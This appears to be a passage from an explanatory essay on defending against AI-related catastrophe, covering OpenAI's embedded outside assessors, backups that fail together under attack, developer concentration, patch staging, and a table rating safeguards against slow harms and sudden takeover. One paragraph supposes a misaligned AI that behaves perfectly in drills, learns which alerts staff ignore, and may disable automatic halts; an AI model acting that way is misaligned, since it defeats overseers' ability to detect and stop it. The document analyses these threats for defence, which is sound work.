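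In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team may publish the limits on its work, which would help readers judge how far to trust a reassuring result. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

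OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

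These limits matter because the warnings before the Hugging Face attack were scattered among employees who didn't know what others had seen. An assessor might have connected the warnings by reading the employees' messages, but probably not from the model's test results alone.

Even a well-informed assessor may not be able to make a company act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve. Amodei wants governments to be able to block the training or use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this, but expects disputes over which models qualify, because nobody can yet measure the risk well.

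### When someone wants the backup to fail

In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through the computers of the Danish shipping company Maersk. About 150 servers controlled access to the company's network, and they copied one another so that any of them could replace the rest. This protected the network well when a single server broke, but NotPetya wiped nearly all the servers at once. Maersk could rebuild its network only because a power cut had disconnected one server in Ghana.

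Backups that fail independently in accidents may all be vulnerable to the same attack. A main system and an independent backup that are each down 1 percent of the time would rarely be down together by chance. But if one stolen password opens both and an attacker has a 30 percent chance of getting it, the chance of losing both is at least 30 percent. An attacker can also wait until the backup is down for repairs before attacking the main system.

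Partial protection has the same weakness. A company that secures nine of its ten entry points prevents about 90 percent of accidents, if accidents are spread evenly among them, but it may barely hinder an attacker who can find the tenth. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that blocking one route to catastrophe still leaves other routes and shared weaknesses to examine.

A misaligned AI system would be an unusual adversary because it might already have legitimate access. It could behave perfectly in every drill, or learn which alerts staff ignore. Protecting against it requires backups it cannot reach, separate passwords, and people who can act without information from the system. An automatic halt also needs safeguards, because an attacker who could trigger it could use it to close a hospital.

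Protecting a system against an adversary is usually less convenient than protecting it against ordinary faults. A backup disconnected from the network is safer from attack but may be a day out of date, which makes recovery from an ordinary fault slower.

### A few developers or many

Supervising three developers of powerful AI is easier than supervising 20. If each had a 2 percent chance per year of losing control of a dangerous model, the chance of at least one doing so in a given year would be about 6 percent with three developers and 33 percent with 20. A smaller group could also agree to slow down more easily.

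But if hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on those three developers, one fault could disable many services. Concentration would also give the developers' leaders great power over everyone else. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Amodei's company is winning the race. If a few companies are to control the most capable AI, assessors and governments need enough authority to control those companies.

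Buying from varied suppliers reduces the risk that many systems fail together, but it can support more developers of powerful models, which spreads dangerous abilities. Buyers can avoid part of this conflict because a backup doesn't have to be as capable as the system it replaces. A hospital could use a leading model for difficult diagnoses and fall back on an older model, ordinary software or trained staff for essential work. People are the most useful backup here, since they differ from every AI model and employing them doesn't spread hacking ability.

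The hospital loses more when it has to switch to a weaker backup. Limiting powerful AI to a few developers may also give only temporary protection, because OpenAI expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to soon match the abilities used in the Hugging Face attack.

### Patching today or testing first

Organisations also have to choose between fixing a flaw quickly and checking that the fix works. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1 percent of them first, about 85,000 would have crashed and the company could have stopped the release. It has since adopted staged releases for such updates.

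Testing a patch on a few computers first leaves the others open to attack. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers, and a patch has a 0.5 percent chance of breaking all of them. Installing it everywhere at once breaks five servers on average. The company could instead test the patch on ten servers for three days. If attackers compromise 0.1 percent of unpatched servers a day, they compromise about three during the test, so testing first is better. If AI helps attackers triple that rate, they compromise about nine, and installing the patch immediately is better.

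The best choice can therefore change as AI improves, even if patch reliability stays the same. Faster testing and the ability to undo a bad patch quickly would both ease the conflict. Organisations whose failure would endanger lives could also install the same patch hours apart, although the last to install it would stay exposed the longest.

### Stopping an AI that people need

OpenAI can pause a test within 30 minutes because nobody depends on it. The same rule would be dangerous for an AI system that ran a hospital, unless the staff could take over. Such fallback capacity is usually a defence against outages and loss of skill, but it also makes shutting down a misaligned system practical, even when the evidence of misalignment is uncertain. Without fallback capacity, each new safeguard that stops AI automatically adds another way for an essential service to fail.

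The ratings in this table are judgements about how each measure works, because none has faced either kind of catastrophe.

| Measure | Against slow harms | Against sudden takeover | Helps with both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal permissions that expire | Make people reconsider each transfer of control | Limit what a misaligned agent can reach | **Yes** |
| Inventories of AI components and suppliers | Reveal shared suppliers | Show where a suspect model is running | **Yes** |
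| Varied suppliers | Reduce common-cause failures | Make it easier to replace one model, but may spread dangerous abilities | Partly |
| Drills with the AI switched off | Preserve skills and expose dependence | Make a shutdown practical | **Yes** |
| Automatic halts | Stop sudden runaway errors, but not gradual drift | Buy time if the AI cannot disable them | Partly |
| Liability and insurance | Make some careless choices expensive | Encourage care beforehand, but cannot compensate for a takeover | Partly |
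| EU rules on banks' critical suppliers | Expose concentration and require exit plans | Little direct effect | Mainly slow harms |
| Development delays and waiting periods | Give institutions a little longer to adapt | Give safety work more time | Mainly takeover |
| Rules for stopping suspect runs | Little effect on dependence | Can interrupt an attack at an early stage | Mainly takeover |
| Outside assessors in AI companies | Can reveal how far AI has replaced human researchers | Can find dangerous behaviour and weak safeguards | Partly |
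| Backups that the AI cannot reach | Speed recovery from outages | May survive a deliberate attack | **Yes** |
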